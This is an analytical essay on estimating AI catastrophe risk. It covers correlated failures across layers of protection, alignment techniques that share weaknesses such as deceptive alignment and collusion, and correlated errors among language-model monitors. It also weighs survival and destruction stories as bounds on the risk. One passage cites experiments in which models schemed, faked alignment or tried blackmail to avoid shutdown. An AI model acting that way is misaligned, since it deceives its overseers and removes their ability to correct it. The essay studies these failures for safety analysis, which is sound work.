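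METR was more critical of another part of Anthropic's reporting, which argued that the company's models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. One of its objections, in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), was that AI might greatly speed up AI research before it could automate all of it, and that the argument overlooked this possible danger.

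Scoring the claims Anthropic made could not have revealed this gap, because the argument would have failed to cover the danger even if each claim were 99.9% likely. A complete case would also need to claim that partial automation is safe, which would probably lower its score. The longer argument would deserve the lower score, because the shorter one left out a doubt that already existed.

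## Whether many layers of protection mirror many routes to catastrophe

A developer can train a model to behave well, monitor what it does, limit what it can access and keep a way to shut it down, hoping that at least one of these protections will work if the others fail. Engineers call this defence in depth, and each protection is a layer.

"Any one layer can save us" has the same form as "any one route can ruin us". Both claims are disjunctive, so both gain support from a longer list. But a longer list helps much less when the items on it share causes. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the two extremes for layers. Ten layers that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together one time in ten billion if they are independent. If they are perfectly correlated, so that each fails exactly when the others do, they will all fail together 10% of the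 time, and nine of the ten are useless. The same calculation works for ten routes to ruin:

| | If independent | If perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of ten layers works, each with a 90% chance | 99.99999999% | 90% |
| At least one of ten routes leads to ruin, each with a 10% chance | 65% | 10% |

Correlation between alternatives weakens whichever argument relies on having many of them. It makes catastrophe more likely in the top row and less likely in the bottom one.

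### One condition that defeats four layers

Suppose a system has four layers, and each fails 30% of the time. If they are independent, all four fail together 0.3⁴ of the time, or 0.8%. Now suppose that in 10% of cases a single condition defeats all four. Perhaps the AI's work has become too difficult for anyone to judge, and every layer depends on somebody judging it. For each layer still to fail 30% of the time overall, it must fail about 22% of the time when the condition is absent:

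0.10 + 0.90 × 0.222 = 0.30

The chance that all four fail is then

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.222⁴ = 0.102, or about 10%

This is nearly 13 times the independent figure, but testing the layers one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each layer looks exactly as reliable as before. Adding six more layers of the same kind would reduce the 10.2% only to 10.0%, whereas making the shared condition half as common would reduce it to about 5%.

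A layer's own failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how much protection it adds. Suppose the existing protection fails 10% of the time. Adding a second layer that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, leaves a 5% chance that both fail. Adding instead a layer that fails 30% of the time, independently of the first, leaves only a 3% chance. Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often prioritize techniques that fail in unusual ways, even over techniques that fail less often.

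The four layers also make a story about doom in four stages, in which each protection fails in turn:

| Stage | Judged alone | Given that the earlier layers failed |
|---|---|---|
| First layer fails | 30% | 30% |
| Second layer fails | 30% | 48% |
| Third layer fails | 30% | 76% |
| Fourth layer fails | 30% | 93% |
| **All four fail** | **0.8%** | **10.2%** |

The figures in the last column rise because each failure is evidence that the shared condition is present. After three failures, the condition is about 91% likely to be present. Yudkowsky and Harms accuse skeptics of leaving out this conditioning. "The stages are correlated" and "the layers share failures" are the same claim about the same events. A skeptic who multiplies four 30% chances together to show that doom is unlikely makes the same mistake as a developer who does so to show that a product is safe. Correcting the mistake raises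 the estimated chance of catastrophe in both cases.

Defence in depth doesn't exempt a safety argument from the chain-length penalty either, because the argument then needs a claim about how the layers' failures are related. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that Dung and Mai's ten layers fail independently, and think their failures are otherwise perfectly correlated. The chance that all ten fail is then about 0.1%, which is ten million times the original one in ten billion. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the 1% doubt about independence.

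### Routes that share a premise

Lists of routes to ruin need the same scrutiny. In the earlier example, Critch and Tsimerman's five pathways to extinction each had a 10% chance, which makes the chance of at least one 41% if they are independent. But all five need an AI powerful enough to play a decisive part in killing nearly everyone. Suppose there is a 20% chance that such an AI will exist, and that each pathway then has a 50% chance. Each pathway still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is now

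0.20 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 0.19

Adding twenty more pathways that need the same AI could not raise this above 20%.

A simple test for any such list is to find a premise that several routes need, and then estimate the total risk twice, once assuming that the premise is true and once assuming that it is false:

P(ruin) = P(premise) × P(any route if it is true) + P(not premise) × P(any route if it is false)

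If almost no risk remains when the premise is false, the routes on the list all depend on that premise, and the argument they form can be no stronger than it is. If a lot of risk remains, some of the routes provide support that doesn't depend on the premise.

The answer can differ between premises, even for the same list. An AI that decides to kill everyone must have goals that conflict with ours, but a state could order an obedient AI to do it. Bentham's Bulldog could therefore reasonably add about 8% for misuse to his 2.6% for misaligned AI. Gradual loss of control likewise doesn't require AI to improve itself explosively. Soares's list of ways to fail does worse on this test, because most of them matter much less if alignment turns out to be easy. The test also applies to lists of ways to survive, such as the four that Cappelen and colleagues describe.

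A shared premise does little to weaken an argument unless the premise is doubtful. All five pathways assume very capable AI, but if that were 95% likely and each pathway still had a 10% chance overall, the total chance of catastrophe would fall only from 41.0% to 40.5%.

Shared premises also mean that a single discovery can change the total probability of catastrophe a lot. In the example with the 20% premise, learning that the powerful AI will exist raises the probability from 19% to 97%. Someone who doubts catastrophe mainly because they expect AI to stay weak would have to revise their estimate in roughly the same way. A discovery that made alignment easy would lower the probability by closing many routes at once.

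### What alignment techniques have in common

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses among seven techniques for making AI safe:

- **RLHF** trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- **RLAIF** uses ratings from another AI, which follows written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalization** uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model.
- **Debate** has two AI systems argue in front of a judge.
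- **Representation engineering** finds concepts such as honesty inside a model and strengthens or weakens them.
- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own.
- **Iterated amplification** has a person split hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results.

They compared these with seven conditions that could make a technique fail. Safety may cost more than developers will pay. AI may become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps. It may start pretending to be aligned early in training, or several AIs may collude. Training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, may make a model behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Judging work may be little easier than doing it. Finally, a model may learn to behave well in training but not elsewhere. The table shows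 which techniques each condition threatens:

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
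| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

RLHF is a standard part of model training today, and RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization also fit easily into it. But all three techniques share five of the seven weaknesses, so combining them gives no clear protection against those five. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these techniques alone carries high risk.

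Debate and representation engineering make a much better pair, because only poor generalization clearly threatens both. But nobody has shown that debate works in a highly capable general system. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses in theory, but both are expensive, and they offer no protection if nobody pays to use them. Poor generalization threatens six of the seven techniques, so it is the weakness in the table closest to the condition that defeats all four layers in the earlier example.

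The table doesn't give the numbers needed for that example. "Yes" means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under a condition. That chance could be 5% or 90%, and two techniques with the same weakness may still fail on different occasions. Dung and Mai don't estimate how likely the conditions are, and they call their analysis highly exploratory. Some of the entries are also debatable. In their discussion, Dung and Mai say that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table rates it as not vulnerable to either. They also treat extreme capability as a weakness of Scientist AI, which the table leaves unclear.

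They also leave out monitoring and safety testing, which may fail for different reasons. Some of the techniques may also be hard to combine. The analysis is most useful for identifying where to look for shared failures.

Dung and Mai compare defence in depth to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens when the holes in every slice line up. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, object that this model treats failure as random. Drawing on disasters such as the Challenger explosion, they argue that organizations often multiply small failure probabilities for separate components and get a false sense of control. They describe workplaces where people are always rushing and nobody wants to hear bad news. Such a workplace could easily weaken all of a company's layers of protection at once, even if each layer uses different technology.

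Kroll and colleagues also point out that accidents can happen when every component works as its designers specified. Calculating the chance that all the layers fail will miss these accidents.

### Programs that fail together

Software engineers have measured shared failures directly. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program for the same task, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

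Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed on the same test 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened about 126 times. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Four students had all compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, a mistake that gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. The programs that failed together came from both universities, so a shared classroom doesn't explain the result. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

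Supporters of N-version programming blamed the students' methods. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their critics had never tested for independence, and that a NASA-led group had reached the same conclusion using programs that teams wrote with a method close to the critics' own. They also said that they had rejected only the assumption of independence and had never called the technique useless.

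By their figures, an average program failed on about 700 tests in a million, and an average group of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on only about one. Three programs were therefore much safer than one, but much less safe than the simple calculation predicted.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the first 200 tests. On the next million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115. A common mistake was to draw the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

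Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for more than half of the 387, and voting easily overrides a single bad program. Voting did much less to prevent failures caused by mistakes that programs shared. About 32% of the groups of three failed at least once, and the worst group failed 419 times. For the average to be 131, most of the groups that failed at all must have failed nearly that often, probably because two of their three programs had the same fault.

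In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that testing can't show that a set of programs is independent enough when the required failure rate is extremely low, and that subjective arguments for independence are too weak to make up for this. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to claim that a stack of AI safeguards has only a one in ten billion chance of failing.

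### How similar are language models' mistakes?

A model that checks another model is a layer of protection, and it is most useful when it doesn't share the other model's mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. When one model graded others, it tended to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it accepted the errors it shared with them.

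*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. It compared 130 models in groups of similar ability, looking only at pairs from different developers. If the trend continues, the most capable checkers will also be the most likely to miss the best models' mistakes.

The evidence from programming is less clear about this trend. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. The stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Letting five programs vote still raised reliability only from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. When the same model wrote all five programs, the figure was only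 24%. Asking for the program in a different way made almost no difference. Failures also coincided more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a program has to handle, which is worrying because safeguards matter most in unusual situations.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. On 568 questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If n forecasters make errors of similar size with correlation r, their average is as accurate as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent models, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent people.

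The claim that "any one layer can save us" also depends on how the layers are combined, because it is true only if one layer can stop the system by itself. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models gave the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so they often outvoted the models that got it right. Letting every layer stop the system by itself would cause more false alarms. If each of 15 independent monitors wrongly objects to 5% of harmless actions, at least one will object to 54% of them.

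These studies measured ordinary mistakes in exams, code and forecasts, and dangerous behavior may follow a different pattern. Even so, given their results, the burden of proof is on developers who treat different models as independent safeguards.

### Several arguments for one claim

Buhl and colleagues suggested supporting their debate argument with other, independent arguments for the same claim. Each of these would be a leg. A layer, by contrast, is a safeguard such as a monitor, and its failure makes harm more likely. If a leg fails, people have less reason to believe that the system is safe, but the system is as safe as it was before.

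In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) calculate how much a second leg adds to a safety argument. Suppose engineers want to show that a reactor's protection software fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If it handles 4,603 demands without failing, they can be 99% confident, provided the tests resemble real use. If they are only 99% sure that the tests do, their doubt roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. A leg with different assumptions, such as a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, can remove the extra doubt, but more tests of the same kind can't, because they depend on the same assumption.

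They use a cautious formula for two similar legs:

doubt ≤ a(1 − r) + r

Here a is the doubt that remains even if a leg's assumptions are true, and r is the chance that both legs' assumptions are false. If a is 10% and each leg's assumptions have a 10% chance of being false, one leg alone gives 81% confidence. Two legs give the following:

| Chance that both legs' assumptions are false | Confidence from two legs |
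|---|---|
| 10% (they are always false together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (the same as if independent) | 89.1% |
| 0% | 90% |

The total can't exceed 90% because the formula counts two sound legs as no better than one. Combining different kinds of evidence can exceed that limit. For example, a testing leg that gives 81% alone and a proof that gives 90% alone give 98.1% together if their assumptions are independent.

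Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that evidence from testing and a proof about the software would be independent. If engineers found that their tests didn't resemble real use, they would probably wonder whether they had also misunderstood what the software was supposed to do, which would undermine the proof. Bloomfield and Littlewood also cite research showing that physicists were overconfident for more than a century about how accurately they had measured constants such as the speed of light, even though rivals were checking their work.

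A second leg can also make people less confident. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models an assessor who combines testing with a proof. In one plausible case, either leg alone left 12% doubt and both together left 4.5%, a large improvement, though multiplying the two doubts would have suggested 1.4%. In another case, successful tests alone raised confidence from 80% to 99.96%, and a successful proof alone raised it to 96.6%. With both, confidence was only 96.7%, so adding the proof to the tests increased the doubt from 0.04% to 3.3%.

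This happened because the successful proof raised the assessor's doubt about the specification. The assessor was almost certain that the specification was right, but thought that only about 1% of systems are flawless, so a system had less than a 1% chance of passing if the specification was correct. In the model, every system passes if the specification is wrong. The successful proof was therefore over a hundred times more likely with a wrong specification, and the assessor's doubt rose from about 0.04% to nearly 4%. In this example, a wrong specification almost always meant that the procedure for judging the tests was wrong too, so the successful tests lost much of their value as evidence.

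Littlewood and Wright searched for numbers that would produce this result, and they admit that some of the assessor's beliefs seem unrealistic. They take no position on how often it happens with real experts. But it cannot happen in the simplest layered system, where either of two protections can prevent the harm alone, because adding a second protection can't make the system less reliable as long as it doesn't interfere with the first.

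The suspicion of good news seems very relevant to AI because alignment tests may miss problems, as METR warned in Anthropic's case. If a company expects most models to have at least small flaws and its newest model passes every test perfectly, the tests may be missing something. Any other leg of the safety argument that relies on the same tests, or on the same people's idea of what misalignment looks like, then deserves less confidence.

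## Whether each argument gives an estimate or only a bound

A false step in an argument removes a reason to believe the conclusion but doesn't make it false. AI could still cause a catastrophe if one of Carlsmith's six premises is false, just as a system may still be safe when one leg of the argument for its safety fails.

If ten steps together entail a conclusion, and each is 95% likely given the earlier ones, the conclusion is at least about 60% likely. The argument doesn't cover the other 40% of cases, where at least one step is false. The conclusion might be true in all of those cases or none, so its probability could be anywhere from about 60% to 100%. Adding enough steps might lower the bound to 5%, which would make the argument much weaker but wouldn't mean that the conclusion is unlikely.

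### Floors and ceilings

Correctly multiplying the conditional probabilities of the stages on the way to a catastrophe gives the probability that all the stages happen. That product is an upper bound on the probability of the catastrophe if the catastrophe requires every stage, and a lower bound if the stages together guarantee it.

| The listed stages | What follows | The product is |
|---|---|---|
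| All necessary | P(catastrophe) ≤ P(all stages) | A ceiling |
| Together sufficient | P(catastrophe) ≥ P(all stages) | A floor |
| Both | P(catastrophe) = P(all stages) | An estimate |
| Neither | Nothing | Possibly too high or too low |

Carlsmith's premises are together sufficient for an existential catastrophe, since the last one states that the loss of control is one. They aren't all necessary, because a catastrophe could happen in other ways, so his original 5% is a lower bound on the total risk. He doubted that other routes made up close to half of the danger, and anyone who agrees can add an upper bound of about 10%. Silver's 2% chance of Trump winning the nomination was also a lower bound at best, since Trump won without going through the sixth stage.

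A safety argument limits the risk from the other side. Suppose a risk argument supports at least a 5% chance of a catastrophe, and a safety argument supports at least an 80% chance of avoiding the same catastrophe. The risk is then between 5% and 20%. Adding uncertain steps to the risk argument lowers the floor, and adding them to the safety argument raises the ceiling. In the next table, each step of the risk argument is 60% likely and each step of the safety argument is 98% likely, given the earlier steps:

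| Steps in each argument | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.004% | 33% |

The chain-length penalty therefore makes the range wider from both ends. It doesn't move the risk itself toward zero or toward 100%.

Both arguments have to be about the same outcome, so a safety case for one model doesn't set an upper bound on the risk from all AI. The period also matters, because the total risk can only stay the same or grow as the period gets longer. A lower bound on the risk up to 2070 therefore also holds for the next thousand years, but an upper bound may not.

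### Four survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues estimate the risk from the survival side, over a few thousand years. They call each way of surviving a survival story, and they list four:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
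- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to destroy humanity.

They compare this to tossing up to four coins, each of which may be biased. If the first lands heads, humanity survives. If it lands tails, humanity tosses the next, and four tails mean destruction. Multiplying the four chances of tails gives the chance of destruction. They work through five sets of figures:

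| Chance that the story comes true if the earlier ones fail | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Destruction** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** | **65.6%** |

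The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, but the pessimist's chance of survival is still about a third of the optimist's. Multiplying probabilities magnifies disagreements about small probabilities much more than disagreements about large ones.

Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is too confident, because every story has serious problems. Millions of AIs no smarter than people might be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and its weapons, so a technical plateau would have to begin early. A ban needs the whole world to agree, but each country gains by continuing to develop AI. AI may compete with people for resources or resist human control, and oversight has to keep working through repeated periods of danger.

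They conclude that the risk is significant, for example at least 5%. Suppose the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity. To keep the total risk under 5%, alignment or oversight must then have at least a 75% chance of working if the plateaus fail. The authors consider this a strong view. Bentham's Bulldog would readily accept it, because his two alignment stages alone imply a 91% chance that alignment works.

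They also claim that their approach shifts the burden of proof. Stories of destruction sound speculative, so skeptics only need to criticize them. Asking for a survival story makes skeptics explain how humanity will survive, and their explanations may be just as speculative. Vredenburgh agrees that debates normally start by assuming survival and that this approach reverses the starting point. Asking for survival stories is useful because it exposes assumptions that skeptics might otherwise leave unstated. But being unable to explain how humanity will survive isn't itself a reason to think it won't.

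### Stories missing from the list

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), replied that the calculation gives only an upper bound, because humanity dies only if every way of surviving fails, including any that the list leaves out. Dung's example is a world with many rival superhuman AIs. Their goals might all conflict with ours, but they might still stop one another from taking over.

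One could stretch "oversight" to include rival AIs, or add a fifth story called "anything else". Dung answers that either change would complete the list without fixing the estimates. If people never thought about rival AIs, they didn't allow for them when they chose a number for oversight. They also can't estimate the chance of "anything else" without some idea of what it contains.

Arguments for catastrophe have the opposite weakness. Each describes one or more destruction stories, ways AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity, and any it misses would add to the risk. Dung therefore recommends using both methods, with destruction stories giving a lower bound on the risk and survival stories an upper bound. Neither list has to be complete, and adding scenarios to either can narrow the range.

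If the floor is above the ceiling, at least one estimate is wrong. For example, nobody can consistently accept the moderate optimist's 6.25% as a ceiling and Carlsmith's later figure of more than 10% as a floor if both concern the same outcome. The outcomes may differ slightly, because Cappelen and colleagues don't count a future in which AI rules the world but leaves people a good deal of personal freedom.

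In December 2025, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted in principle that their estimate is an upper bound, and said they were happy to add rival AIs as a fifth story. But they doubted that the bound was far too high. They compared it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons they might not, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. The list may be incomplete, but it would be strange if the friend missed the party for a reason not on it.

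The analogy makes the list look more reliable than it is. We know why people miss parties because we have seen many people miss them, but nobody has seen a civilization survive extremely powerful AI. Still, a missing story must be fairly likely to work for its omission to matter much. If a fifth story has a 20% chance of working when the other four have failed, it lowers the alignment fan's figure from 21.6% to about 17%.

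The concession does more to weaken the claim that the risk is at least 5%. The same fifth story would lower the moderate optimist's 6.25% to exactly 5%, and a slightly more likely story would lower it below 5%. An upper bound of 6.25% is compatible with any smaller risk, including zero. Survival stories can give a minimum only if one can show that the list is nearly complete. Otherwise the minimum has to come from a risk argument.

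Cappelen and colleagues suggested adding a row for "other survival stories", which might turn the bound into an estimate. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, objects that nobody could choose the row's probability sensibly. Giving it 50% halves the moderate optimist's risk to 3.1%. If it then turned out to contain four separate stories, each at 50%, the risk would be 0.39%. Grossi concludes that we probably can't give the risk a number or even a range. The argument against a number is persuasive, but whatever probability the extra row gets, the risk can't rise above the 6.25% implied by the four listed stories, so that figure is still an upper bound.

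Vredenburgh raises a problem that could mean the product is not an upper bound. Some risks build up gradually. In a financial crisis, for example, banks run down their reserves for years and the system looks healthy until a shock brings it down. Fairly weak AI, used throughout the economy and government, might leave society just as fragile. Humanity could then be destroyed even if AI reached a technical plateau. Catastrophe would no longer require all four stories to fail, which the upper bound assumes.

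Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI able to cause extinction over hundreds of years is too powerful to count as a technical plateau. This fixes the logic but has the same limitation as Dung's "anything else" story. The upper bound holds only if people had slow collapse in mind when they estimated the probability of a technical plateau.

### Arguments over the numbers

An upper bound is also only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc argues that Cappelen and colleagues gave little reason to doubt the alignment story. Cappelen and colleagues expect AI to have goals that conflict with ours. But countries have conflicting goals too, which alone isn't a good reason to expect one of them to destroy humanity. They also expect AI to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Svarc answers that wanting some power is different from wanting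 it regardless of the consequences. For example, a parent needs resources to look after a child, but doesn't pursue them without limit.

Svarc also finds their evidence weak. One paper they cite describes a model that learned to ask the user an unnecessary question before evaluating an expression. Many of the paper's examples were designed to go wrong, and the paper warns that they give little indication of how often such failures happen in practice.

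Cappelen and colleagues answer that they meant only to lower the probability that alignment will succeed, not to prove that it will fail. They point out that countries deter one another because their strength is comparable, which may not be true of people and superintelligent AI. They also cite newer experiments in which models schemed, pretended to be aligned or tried blackmail to avoid a shutdown. These experiments are better evidence than an unnecessary question, but they don't show that such a model would go as far as destroying humanity.

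Raising the probability of alignment to 90% and changing nothing else lowers the moderate optimist's risk from 6.25% to 1.25%, and the alignment fan's from 21.6% to 4.3%. Svarc doesn't argue that 90% is correct, however. Showing that an argument against alignment is weak removes a reason for pessimism, but 90% confidence in alignment would need a separate argument.

Grossi, by contrast, thinks the moderate optimist's 6.25% is too low. Some oversight methods rely on aligned AI to watch other AI, so they are useless once alignment has failed. Suppose oversight in general has a 50% chance of working, and half of that comes from such methods. After alignment fails, its chance is only 25%, and the risk of destruction rises to 9.4%. If a third of the 50% comes from methods that rely on aligned AI and another third from a ban, the risk is 10.4%.

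This is a good reason to check for correlation between the layers, but the exact figures depend on how we divide the methods. Grossi gives each kind equal weight because we have no information that favors one. If we divided the methods that need neither aligned AI nor a ban into two kinds, there would be four kinds, and the same rule would bring the risk back to 9.4%.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

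All these bounds assume that the reasoning behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show what happens when we allow for a mistake. If X is a catastrophe and A means that the argument about it is sound, then

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

A report normally gives only the first of these four probabilities. Suppose it puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if the report is flawed, the total chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

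A flaw can be in the theory, in the model that applies the theory, or in the calculations. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. Calculation errors are also common. The short exchange about survival stories contains at least three, though none changes anyone's conclusion. Cappelen and colleagues give 24% for a case in which four failures, each with a 75% chance, come to 32%. They also apply the factor of 6,561 to survival when it should apply to destruction. Grossi describes the rise from 6.25% to 9.4% as roughly 33%, when it is 50%.

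Ord and colleagues applied the formula to safety arguments about particle colliders. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven, in New York, physicists worried that it might create a particle of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. A safety analysis with about 30 steps put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, more than a million times the analysis's upper limit on the risk.

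The argument did have a flaw, because it relied on the fact that natural collisions hadn't already destroyed the Earth, and nobody would be around to notice if they had. Researchers pointed this out after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected argument put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion a year, so the serious mistake in the original argument did not mean the collider was dangerous.

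The larger concern about the Large Hadron Collider was that it might create a dangerous black hole. The main safety analysis used three arguments. Black holes this small should evaporate. If they didn't, they should be unable to lose their electric charge, and they would be dangerous only if they lost it. If both claims were wrong, the survival of old, dense stars would still show that such black holes grow too slowly to threaten the Earth. The analysis gave no probability of disaster, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of its two authors said at a conference that it was less than 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument can justify that much confidence, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is much larger.

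Ord and colleagues calculated what it would take to keep expected deaths below 1,000, when a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people. Even if the chance of a flaw was only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified such a low figure, and that the safety report shouldn't be the last word.

This is the weakest point in their case against the collider. Most mistakes in a physics paper would not make a black hole swallow the Earth, so 0.15% may be too high. But they are right that someone has to argue for a number. The collider has run safely since, but that doesn't settle the matter, because it would almost certainly have done so even if the risk had been one in a million.

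The next table applies the formula to larger risks, assuming a 10% chance that the argument is flawed and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is:

| Risk according to the argument | Risk after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 1.0% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 99% | 90% |

The correction pulls every figure toward 10%, the risk we would assume if the argument were flawed. It multiplies the smallest risk by 10,000 and hardly affects the middle of the table. It therefore weakens safety arguments for very powerful AI the most, since they usually have to support a very low risk to meet the demanding threshold for deployment. A risk estimate of 10% doesn't change. Ord and colleagues note that the effect is symmetric for extremely high estimates. On these assumptions, someone who is 99% sure of doom should raise the chance of survival from 1% to about 10%.

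Their argument could also be wrong, as they acknowledge. But even if there were a 90% chance that we should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion probability in their first example would still rise to about one in ten million.

### What to assume where the arguments run out

The probability of catastrophe if the argument fails is a default, meaning what we would believe without the argument. In the earlier example, the risk argument supports 5% and the safety argument supports 80% for survival, which leaves 15% undecided. The default determines how much of that 15% counts as risk. The table compares this with much weaker arguments, which support only a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and a 10% chance of survival:

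| Default chance of catastrophe in the undecided cases | Total risk, stronger arguments | Total risk, weaker arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 45% |
| 90% | 18.5% | 81% |

When both sides have only long, doubtful arguments, the default determines almost everything.

People's defaults can change little even after long debate. In a 2023 project described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records, debated for eight weeks. The skeptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

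The skeptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. The worried group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while skeptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future.

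One reader suggested that this last difference follows from the burden of proof, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, which takes several steps. Another answered that this may be true, but long arguments about the future are still usually wrong. A third pointed out that the worried group's summary of its own view began with the claim that survival "requires many things to go right", and on that view the skeptics need the long argument.

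Neither default assumption is as secure as its supporters think. Both groups see about a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, so centuries without such AI are poor evidence about the future they expect. The comparison with humans hunting mammoths is also flawed, because mammoths didn't design and train humans the way people do AI.

Dung thinks that no side may assume its view is true just because nobody has refuted it, and that each should be confident only if it has strong arguments. Svarc suspects that Cappelen and colleagues break this rule by assuming a "default path" to destruction that alignment methods must prevent.

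The philosopher Richard Chappell defends a more modest default in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*. He argues that reasonable uncertainty should leave at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, and that we can't be confident of surviving it for long. He thinks this is enough to justify urgent research and precautions. A reader objected that superintelligence is very unlikely to arrive in any given decade, so the extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Chappell replied that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade of surprising progress, with many experts worried, than in an average one. His reply is convincing about timing, but it doesn't show how dangerous superintelligence would be.

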